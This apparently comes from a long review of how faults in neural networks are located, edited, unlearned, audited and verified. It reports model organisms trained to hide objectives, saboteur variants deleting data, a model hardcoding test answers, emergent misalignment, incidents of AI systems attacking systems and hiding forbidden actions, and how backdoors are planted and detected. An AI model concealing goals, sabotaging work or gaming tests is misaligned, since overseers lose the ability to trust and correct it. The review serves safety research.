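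These networks are tiny and have spare capacity for such a simple task. When they had to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, though the decline levelled off after four functions. A real model does far more with its neurons, so fewer explanations might fit it. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

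How much this matters depends on the engineer's goal. Any circuit that correctly predicts the effect of a change may be enough for a repair. To rule out a component, however, the engineer needs to know that it is absent from every valid explanation, which a single circuit can't establish.

### Explanations of untrained networks

The dead salmon in the paper's title comes from a 2009 study. Researchers put a dead fish in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain activity that seemed to respond to the photographs. They had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

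*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites earlier work in which two interpretability methods, circuit discovery and sparse autoencoders, produced convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. Its own experiments used probes, small classifiers that read information from a layer. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing. But they did not do significantly better on any layer than probes on the same layer of 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

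The likely reason is that the words themselves carry much of the information, and random layers preserve some of it. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that a particular layer computes sentiment, although BERT may still have learned something about it. For parts of speech, however, BERT's middle layers clearly beat the random copies. In the small language model Pythia-160M, the final layers also represented the locations of places more clearly than random layers did.

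To decide whether a result could be due to chance, the researcher runs the same analysis on B randomised networks and calculates

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 randomised networks matches the real one, p is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100 randomised networks, p can be as low as 0.0099.

### Controls for a fault search

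A similar test would help with suspiciousness scores, which also compare many neurons at once. Suppose that 2 of 100 test inputs fail, and that each of 10,000 neurons is active on two randomly chosen inputs. There are 4,950 possible pairs of inputs, so about two neurons will be active on exactly the failing pair and get a perfect Ochiai score by chance. The engineer can test for this by shuffling the labels "failed" and "passed" and repeating the search. If the top score is often just as high after shuffling, the original score is weak evidence that the neuron is involved in the failure.

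Researchers who study circuits already use some controls. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100. This shows that not just any set of that size would do. But the test is fairly easy to pass, because a random set of edges may not even connect the input to the output. It also doesn't show whether a different, carefully chosen circuit would work equally well.

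*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated its search with three different samples of prompts to test whether the result was stable. The circuits overlapped by 80 to 100% (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit), so the result is unlikely to depend on a lucky sample. But a search that always tests A before B would report B every time and still miss A, so repeated runs should also vary the method and the order of removal. If they return different circuits, the engineer should keep all of them as candidates and look for an intervention for which they predict different results.

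The most direct control for a fault search is to plant a fault. An engineer can change a weight in a working copy of the network, run the search on the resulting failures, and check whether it ranks that weight near the top. The planted faults should be of several kinds and in several layers. In the XOR network, a test that only removed the outgoing weight would have made the Ochiai score look perfect, even though the score cannot find the stuck unit.

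## Is the place where a behaviour is found the place to repair it?

If changing a suspicious component improves the behaviour, an engineer may take this as evidence that the search found the right place. Researchers have tested this reasoning mostly on facts that language models store, such as the city where a landmark stands, because a single prompt can check the answer. Most of these experiments replace a true fact with a false one, so they are only indirect evidence about repairing errors that arose in training.

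### Tracing a fact

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching used to look for the internal states that carry a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They ran each prompt three times. In the clean run, the model receives "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save its activations. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the model usually no longer predicts "Seattle". In the last run, they keep the noise but restore the saved state at one token and one layer, then let the model compute the rest as normal.

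If P is the probability of the right answer, the two effects they measure are

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

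Meng and colleagues then repeated the test with the MLP outputs at that token fixed at their corrupted values. Restoring a very early state no longer helped, but restoring a later one still did. They inferred that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve stored facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could store any fact equally well.

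### The rank-one edit

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method for rewriting a single fact, was developed to test this account. The last step of an MLP layer multiplies its neurons' activations, k, by a matrix W to produce the update v = Wk. ROME treats k as a key that identifies the fact's subject and v as the value stored under that key.

The new key, k\*, is the average of the neurons' activations at the subject's last token after various random openings. An optimisation procedure finds a new value, v\*, that makes the model give the desired answer while changing its predictions after "The Space Needle is a" as little as possible. ROME then replaces W with

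Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

where C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Including C steers the change away from directions that other subjects often use.

Suppose the key for the Space Needle is (1, 0), its old value is (2, 0) for Seattle and its new value is (0, 2) for Paris. If we ignore C, the edit adds (−2, 2) multiplied by the first number of the input key. The Space Needle receives the whole change, a subject with the key (0, 1) receives none, and a subject with the key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60% of it. An edit can therefore also affect subjects with similar keys.

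On a standard test of 10,000 statements, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% afterwards. The edit adds multiples of a single vector to the weights, which leaves a pattern. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this pattern to identify the edited layer, but finding that layer doesn't show where the model stored the original fact.

### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

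ROME's success seemed to support causal tracing, since the traces had suggested which layers to edit. But those traces were averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) examines whether the trace for an individual fact predicts where an edit to that fact will succeed.

They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, already knew. Many appeared to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, where researchers usually made edits. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect around a layer as a fraction of the probability that the noise had removed. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at that layer and calculated

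rewrite score = (P(after) − P(before)) / (1 − P(before))

where P is the probability of the false answer. If an edit raises it from 0.2 to 0.8, the score is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. They repeated this at nine layers.

At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The researchers also fitted statistical models that predicted the rewrite score from the tracing effect, the choice of layer, or both.

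| Information used | Variation in edit success explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The 94.7% probably reflects mainly the poor results at the last layer. The average rewrite score was above 96% at every other tested layer, which left little other variation for tracing to explain. But the conclusion also held for other measures of success, including whether an edit carried over to paraphrases and whether it left facts about similar subjects unchanged.

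Hase and colleagues then tried to make the editing task more like causal tracing. In one of their examples, the model should complete the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" with "Spain".

| Task | Prompt | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Normal | Make "Sweden" more likely |
| Tracing reversal | Normal | Make the model's answer to the noised prompt more likely |
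| Fact erasure | Normal | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Subject noised | Make "Spain" more likely |

They tried each task with ROME, with a related method that spreads its change over several layers, and with ordinary training restricted to either one layer or five. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain than in the first experiment, but the tracing results added at most 3.2 percentage points. They helped most clearly with fact forcing, which uses the same noised prompts as tracing but has little practical value, and did almost nothing to help erase facts.

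### How one layer can override another

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information stored at an earlier or later layer. The residual stream makes this possible because it adds up the layers' updates. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together add 5 to the score for "Spain". An edit that adds 8 to the score for "Sweden" gives "Sweden" the higher score whether the edit is at layer 6 or layer 25. In a real network, each layer's update also depends on the updates before it, so the effect of an edit is less predictable than this sum. But an override can still succeed without changing the weights that produce "Spain".

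This account fits the conjecture that any middle layer could store a fact. The evidence counts against using a trace to choose which of those layers to edit, but not against using one to find where information is present during a run. Hase and colleagues still credit causal tracing with revealing the role of MLP layers at the subject's last token, and ROME works better on average when it targets that token than when it targets another. They caution that they studied short English prompts on two fairly small models.

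### Successful edits at random places

Overriding also makes a successful edit weaker evidence of where a behaviour is located. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) examined an earlier claim that 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model controlled whether it answered truthfully. These were the heads whose activations best allowed probes to distinguish true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to their outputs made the model more truthful, while doing the same to 16 random heads usually had no noticeable effect.

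That comparison used the same activations both to choose the heads and to design the edit, so it is a weaker control than it looks. Wang and Veitch instead trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these edits, random heads often worked as well as the selected ones, and both did about as well as training across all the heads. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that each achieved the same result alone, though none of the five had stood out in the probes.

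The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may have some special connection to truthfulness. But a trained edit can add a behaviour that its location did not previously produce, whereas removing a component adds no trained replacement. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating selected attention heads can remove a targeted capability. This is better evidence that the model uses those heads, although they may only read information stored elsewhere.

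### Editing the lookup or the readout

In some experiments, a different kind of localisation did improve editing. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that causal tracing tends to select the components that turn a fact into an answer rather than the layers that look the fact up. They studied facts about which sport an athlete plays, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to read the sport from each layer's activations and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly.

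The researchers then changed the sport the model gives for 16 or 64 athletes by training only the chosen layers. Many methods can produce the new answer on the original kind of prompt, so the researchers also tested whether the edits carried over to multiple-choice questions. On these questions, edits to the lookup layers beat edits to every other choice of weights by more than 40% in accuracy.

The old facts were also harder to bring back after edits at the lookup layers. When the researchers retrained the edited models on the correct sports for half of the athletes, models edited according to causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the facts about the other half, while models edited at the lookup layers recovered only about 20%. Probes could still read the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of the models edited according to causal tracing, so those edits had changed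 the answer without removing the fact.

This advantage depended on the task. When Guo and colleagues edited facts about every athlete in one sport at once, most choices of weights performed about equally. Their results also support the earlier doubts about causal tracing, since edits based on it often did no better than training the whole model. It helped more to know what the layers do, but finding this out for a new kind of fact took manual analysis.

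### Has unlearning removed the knowledge?

Unlearning aims to remove specific knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. It is a demanding test of repair because a model that no longer gives an answer may still contain it. In a November 2026 case study, Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that had been put through unlearning for hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They compared the models' neurons with those of the originals and found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

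Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, had reached a similar conclusion about more ordinary concepts. They identified sets of weights that encode hundreds of concepts in two open models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these weights and mostly suppressed their effect when the model ran. Directly ablating the weights removed the associated knowledge.

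Such studies still have to infer where a model stores its knowledge. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing in advance where the knowledge would be stored. They took profiles of fictional people, with email addresses, phone numbers and other details, from an existing dataset and divided them into groups. They then trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters so that training on each group could change only a randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They applied three unlearning methods and measured how well the resulting weight changes identified the chosen weights, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

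For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of the three methods scored only 0.515, although it suppressed the addresses almost as well as a simple training procedure restricted to the correct weights. That procedure preserved the model's other abilities better, and fewer addresses resurfaced after further training. For numerical details, however, the best method that wasn't given the correct weights was equally good at preventing resurfacing. The storage was also artificial, since ordinary training doesn't confine a person's details to randomly chosen weights.

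Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, reported a result less favourable to localisation. In controlled experiments, they found that effective unlearning does not depend on changing one particular set of weights. The two results are compatible if changing any of many sets of weights can suppress an answer, but changing the weights that store it removes the knowledge more durably. Evidence for this greater durability is still limited.

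Even when an engineer has found the right weights, changing them may damage other knowledge that depends on them. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tested this with six small language models trained on Wikipedia. The models differed in how strongly training separated biology from other topics, and each underwent the same three unlearning methods.

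For the same amount of forgetting, two of the methods did about a quarter as much damage to other topics in the best-separated models as in the most entangled one. With the other method, the damage was only 1.3 times smaller, a difference within the margin of error. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the change in training may have affected more than the overlap between topics. Still, this is some of the most direct evidence that shared representations make a repair harder, apart from the difficulty of finding what to repair.

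### Where a fact is stored, used and overridden

A small example shows why an engineer needs to distinguish these places. Suppose a lookup layer should write +1 for a basketball player but writes −1, which means football. Two later components read this number, one to complete sentences and the other to answer multiple-choice questions. Both work correctly and are used for every athlete. The engineer could try three changes.

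| Change | This player, sentences | This player, multiple choice | Other athletes, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Reverse the sentence reader's sign | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Add 2 after the sentence reader, for this player only | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Correct the stored number | Right | Right | Right |

The fault is in the lookup layer, but causal tracing on sentence prompts would also point to the sentence reader. If the engineer corrupts the player's name, restoring the output of either component brings back the answer "football". Adding 2 takes effect after the reader and overrides the wrong answer without correcting the stored number. The engineer can't distinguish that override from a real repair using sentence prompts, but can with a multiple-choice question. In a trained model, the engineer doesn't know how many separate readers a fact has,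 so a repair that passes every available test may still leave the fault in place.

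## Can a fault be found when nobody knows its symptom?

An engineer who repairs a false fact starts with a prompt that the model gets wrong. If a fault is dormant, the engineer has no such prompt, and most of the search methods described so far cannot begin. A suspiciousness score compares failing inputs with passing ones, so with no failures, the Ochiai score is 0/0 for every neuron. Activation patching requires two prompts on which the model behaves differently, and the engineer doesn't know which two to write.

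Running more tests helps only with faults that common inputs activate. If a fault affects one input in a million, 100,000 random tests have about a 10% chance of including a failure. A backdoor's trigger can be far rarer. If it is one particular string of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10²⁵ strings to try. The tester must also recognise the failure, which could be as subtle as policy advice that slightly favours one country.

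Researchers study this problem by planting a fault in a model and asking people or programs that haven't been told what it is to find it. They call the altered model a "model organism." In most of these tests, the searcher has to describe the hidden behaviour but not name the neurons behind it, so the results are about detecting a fault rather than locating it.

### A game with a hidden objective

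In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models, which developers often use to score a language model's answers during training. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then audited the model, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

The teams' methods included behavioural tests, interpretability tools and searches of the training data. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. One team's failure is weak evidence that the data made the difference, but the result is plausible because training documents can describe a behaviour that the model hides. It is discouraging for anyone who downloads a model without its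 training data.

People can play such a game only once, since afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes using AI agents instead, which can play it many times from the same starting point. One agent noticed signs that the model recommended bottled water too often and confirmed this by questioning the model. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts and often failed because it fixed on an early idea. When many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

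Repetition alone should help, because ten attempts would include at least one success 75% of the time if the attempts were independent. Someone would still have to tell the right answer from the wrong ones. Anthropic also developed and tested the agents on the same game, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

Later tools reduced the need to see a model's training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Agents given these descriptions could succeed on an auditing benchmark without seeing the target model's training data. The training rewards descriptions for helping the second model rebuild the activation, not directly for being true, so the researchers checked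 important findings with other methods.

### Fifty-six models with secrets

The game had one target, which makes it hard to tell a good tool from one that happens to suit that target. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 targets from Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting the behaviour and two ways of training the model to conceal it. The behaviours included flattering users, opposing AI regulation and quietly favouring Russia's interests.

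To plant a behaviour, the researchers trained a model either on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 documents that described it. At first the models often confessed when asked, so the researchers had another model rewrite the confessions to remove the revealing parts, then trained the models on the rewritten versions. In the tougher variant, training also penalised the original confessions.

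The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. It did 16 runs with each tool on each target.

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
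| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of an answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Records of conversations by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools make the model produce text in unusual ways, without examining its internals. This can bring out what the model learned in training. One target, for example, gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When the investigator made it write the user's side of the conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then claimed to work at different AI companies, which exposed the favouritism. With this tool, the investigator succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the easier-to-audit versions, while tools that examined activations did not help.

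Those tools helped with some other targets. One model trained on documents opposed AI regulation. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Across all the document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the stronger concealment training, the same tools lowered it by about 4 percentage points.

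These results seem to conflict with the earlier game, in which Anthropic found interpretability tools essential. But Sheshadri and colleagues modelled their document training on that game, and document-trained models are the ones where internal tools helped. The best tool may therefore depend on how the fault got into the model, which an auditor of a real model often doesn't know.

### When the evidence is there but nobody uses it

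Some failures in AuditBench had little to do with how the target stored its secret. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the text-completion tool, it didn't use the tool at all in two thirds of runs. When it read Petri's records, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did without them, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the records. Pushing a model towards honesty often made it confess to faults it didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

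In another case, the target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder identified relevant features, for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Although this evidence from inside the network was readable, the investigator still needed the right hypothesis to interpret it.

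A human auditor can supply that step. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a shortened version of Anthropic's own audit on five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had trained three of the variants to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 conversations from 700 starting instructions. One researcher, given two hours to read the results, identified all five models correctly.

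The automated auditor's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had usually marked the other two's incriminating conversations correctly, but it left them out of its overall report. Those conversations also barely raised the average scores, much as losing a bed detector barely lowered overall accuracy. The researcher found most of the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

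This test was fairly easy because the saboteurs had no training in concealment, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotage. But the two harmless models misbehaved more than the Claude models Anthropic had released, which made the saboteurs stand out less.

### Are planted faults too easy to find?

A fault that researchers plant quickly may differ from one that arises during months of ordinary training. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used several methods to plant the same three harmless quirks in models. The quirks were treating false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in any military discussion. The researchers adjusted the training so that nearly all the models with a given quirk showed it about equally often. If the quirk was easier to identify from one model's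 internals than from another's, the reason was therefore unlikely to be that the first model showed it more often.

Researchers usually implant a quirk by training a finished model further on examples of it. Szablewski and colleagues also tried a method closer to how a real fault might arise. They repeated a stage of the original training of OLMo2-1B, an open model with public training data, after altering some of the data to fit the quirk. The resulting models were often harder to interpret, as were most models that learned the quirk from another model's answers (distillation).

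Researchers tested four internal methods on models with about a billion parameters. No training method made quirks consistently easy or hard to find across all quirks, tools and model families. High success rates on planted faults may therefore overstate how well the same tools would work on natural ones, though the size of the gap in large models is unknown.

The study also suggests why the standard method leaves such clear traces. Brief training on one subject shifts the model's activations towards that subject, even when the prompt is about something else. Earlier researchers could often reveal a quirk by measuring the average shift and amplifying it, but this worked less well when the training also included unrelated material.

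### Comparison with an earlier version

Measuring such a shift requires a second model, usually the version from before the suspect training. An engineer who trusts that version can use it as the missing standard of correctness and look for what changed, instead of working out what each neuron should do.

Shone and Dunlap compared fine-tuned models with their base versions neuron by neuron. If fine-tuning changes a neuron's activation from a to a′, and the vector it writes to the residual stream from w to w′, the change in its contribution is

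a′w′ − aw = (a′ − a)w + a′(w′ − w)

The first part comes from the neuron being more or less active, and the second from a change in what it writes. For example, if a single coordinate has a = 1 and w = 2 before fine-tuning, and a′ = 3 and w′ = 2.1 after it, the contribution rises from 2 to 6.3. The higher activation accounts for 4 of the 4.3 increase, and the new weight for only 0.3. An engineer who already knew what this neuron does could describe most of the change as the neuron doing the same thing more strongly.

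Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training. They examined models with planted backdoors and models that had picked up traits from another model's seemingly unrelated output. Comparing the weights helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. The neurons are fairly readable, so the auditor could use descriptions of them without first training a sparse autoencoder.

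The comparison cannot reveal a fault that was already in the base model, because both versions contain it. Fine-tuning also makes many intended changes, which can hide the one that matters. In 2024, Anthropic tried to find a backdoor with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for two models. It found features belonging to the backdoor but could not separate them from many other differences. Comparing the models in stages, changing the data and the weights separately, was more sensitive but required both versions and the data used to train them.

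### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

A small change inside a model can affect its behaviour on many unrelated subjects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security holes but did not mention them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of open questions were of this kind, compared with none of the original model's. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

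When the researchers changed the training prompts so that users asked for insecure code for a security class, the broad misbehaviour did not appear, so the code alone doesn't explain it. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of character who would secretly give people bad code.

Later the same year, researchers at OpenAI found evidence for this explanation inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after such training. A few features associated with types of character had become more active, and the most influential of these responded to toxic characters in text. Strengthening that feature in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the retrained model reduced them. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples also restored normal behaviour.

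Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues found something similar in Qwen2.5-14B, an open model. They took the average activations during misaligned answers, subtracted the average during aligned ones, and scaled the result to a length of 1 to get a direction v. They then removed that direction from an activation vector h:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

With v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the dot product is 2. Subtracting 2v from h gives h′ = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. Removing a direction extracted from one misaligned model greatly reduced the misbehaviour of others, including some trained on different data, so the models had apparently reached much the same internal state.

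Emergent misalignment appears in many kinds of behaviour, although a single direction inside the network mediates it. An auditor who saw rude answers about history and dangerous medical advice might therefore look for two faults instead of one. The direction need not be confined to a few neurons. In the example, removing v changes both coordinates of h, and a direction in a real model can involve thousands of coordinates.

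These experiments help less with finding an unknown fault, because the researchers already had misaligned answers to compare with aligned ones. But once someone has found such a direction, others can check new models for it. The OpenAI team could use the toxic-character feature to predict which retrained models would misbehave.

### Backdoors and the problem of base rates

A planted backdoor can give an auditor much less to see, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft showed in *Lazare, veni foras* that a backdoor in a capable AI agent can occupy fewer than ten neurons. This is an extreme case of a local fault, since it is small, has an exact location, and does not show up on ordinary benchmarks.

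A fault can be found in the weights even when nobody knows its symptom. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can identify anomalous edits to the weights. A detector built by one such agent flagged 91.4% of the altered test models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the unaltered ones, without a clean copy of the model for comparison. This is strong evidence that, at least for this type of edit, a fault in a handful of neurons can be found among the rest.

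A warning from the detector is less likely to be correct when altered models are rare. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 is altered and a public library scans 100,000 models.

| | Altered | Unaltered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 91 | 9,690 | 9,781 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 90,210 | 90,219 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 91 of the 9,781 flagged models, or 0.93%, are altered. For half of them to be altered, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 9.7% to about 0.09%. The detector is still useful for deciding what to examine first, because a flagged model is nine times as likely to be altered as one chosen at random. If a company had reason to think that 1 in 10 of its models had been tampered with, it could expect 51% of the flagged ones to be altered.

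A negative result is more informative in this example. About 1 in 10,500 unflagged models is altered, compared with 1 in 1,000 models before the scan. That is reassuring for one user, but the library would still distribute nine altered models.

A company that suspects an insider can usually do better, because it has its own earlier copy of the model. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing each model with the base model its publisher declares. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, whereas a backdoor of this kind changes a few by a lot. An average over all the weights could hide that difference, so the comparison should also include the largest individual changes.

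### Finding the trigger

Even a correct warning leaves the engineer with a suspect model and no input that makes it fail. For some backdoors, the trigger can be recovered from the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models with backdoors tend to memorise the examples used to plant them, so methods for extracting memorised text can recover some of those examples. The trigger also produces unusual patterns in the model's attention heads and outputs. The researchers built a scanner that uses these signs together to reconstruct possible triggers. Once it finds the right one, the engineer has failing inputs and can use ordinary diagnostic methods.

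The scanner relies on the backdoor having come from training examples. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* describes a benchmark with several kinds of attack, including one designed to evade detection. Some techniques detected that a model had been poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

Knowing what the backdoor does may not be enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tested this with triggers that have a meaning, such as the year being 2028, rather than arbitrary strings. They searched for a vector that made the model perform the known bad action when added to its activations. They then looked for sparse autoencoder features that resembled the vector, hoping these would describe the trigger. This worked for simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic models. It may have failed because many vectors can force an action, just as many edits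 can override a stored fact, and most of those vectors need not resemble the trigger.

An engineer who can't find a backdoor's trigger might try to disable the backdoor without it. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about the more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone has altered them to no longer refuse requests. Comparing these models' weights with the originals would show changes in every one, whether or not it had a backdoor.

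Anthropic had published a probe that could detect when a model with a backdoor was about to misbehave, using a direction calculated from a few simple questions. Harabor and colleagues built directions from six of those questions and pushed the models' activations along them. This switched off the backdoors no better than pushing along random directions did, and no single push worked across a whole family of models without breaking them.

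The result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because a direction can carry information about a behaviour without controlling it. The attention heads that best revealed truthfulness had a similar limitation. A direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but calculating it requires already knowing the trigger. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that pushing a model along a direction does to its written answers.

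### Investigations after the fact

By the end of 2026, some leading interpretability researchers were spending less time explaining whole networks. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic had for years aimed to break models down into understandable parts and describe how the parts interact. Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that the team now focuses on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

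In a series of incidents, Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators wanted to know what had caused each one, and they often asked what the model had represented internally when it acted and which parts of the situation had influenced it. Such an investigation has an advantage over the auditing games because the incident supplies a failing input. The investigators can change one detail of that input at a time and run the model again.

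The other reason was that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An auditor who relies on a saboteur writing down its hidden goal, as one did in the test by Treutlein and colleagues, will have less written reasoning to examine. Anthropic's team is therefore also developing monitors that inspect activations while a model is in use. These can detect a dormant fault when it becomes active, without anyone having to guess its trigger, but only if they can recognise the resulting activations as a sign of trouble.

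## Can a component be proved harmless?

Engineers use formal verification to try to rule out a dormant fault before any input activates it. They have to specify in advance which outputs are forbidden, then try to prove mathematically that no input in a stated set produces one.

### From tests to proofs

Let f be the network, X a set of inputs and B a set of forbidden outputs. The verification problem is to prove that

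f(x) ∉ B for every x in X

or to find an input for which this is false. For an image classifier, X might contain every version of one photograph of a stop sign in which no pixel changes by more than 2/255 of its range. B would then contain every output that ranks another class above "stop sign". Passing tests can't prove the claim unless they cover all of X.

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives an example of how much tests can miss. A digit classifier reads an image as 16 blocks, each with one of four values. On 510 held-out images, 11 of the blocks were enough to determine all its answers. Over all 4¹⁶ possible images, about 4.3 billion, it needed 15, because each of the four extra blocks could change the answer on some image. Simas could prove this without trying every image because the classifier was a decision tree, whose branches divide the images into groups that get the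 same answer. The blocks are inputs, but tests can be equally misleading about a network's internal components.

A proof about one component alone doesn't show whether the network is safe, because later layers may amplify its error, cancel it or be unaffected by it. Suppose an engineer proves that a damaged weight changes a neuron's activation by at most 0.1. If later layers multiply that change by 100, the output can change by 10. A proof that the component is harmless therefore has to cover its effect on the output.

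### Why each layer loosens the bounds

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, works out the lowest and highest value that each neuron could have, one layer at a time. Suppose two values u and v start anywhere between −1 and 1, and every layer computes

u′ = (u + v)/√2, v′ = (u − v)/√2

Since u and v are at most 1, u′ and v′ are each at most 2/√2 = √2. The next layer starts from these wider ranges, so its bound is 2. Each layer multiplies the bound by √2, so after ten layers it reaches 32.

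The true values never exceed √2. Applying two layers in a row restores the original values, because (u′ + v′)/√2 = u and (u′ − v′)/√2 = v.

| Layers | Interval bound | True maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5.66 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 32 | 1 |

The bounds are loose because the method treats u′ and v′ as independent. u′ reaches √2 only when u and v are both 1, and then v′ is 0. If outputs above 5 were forbidden, the network would be safe at any depth, but interval bounds would prove this with four layers and not with five. In this example, the combination of layering and mixing makes safety harder to prove.

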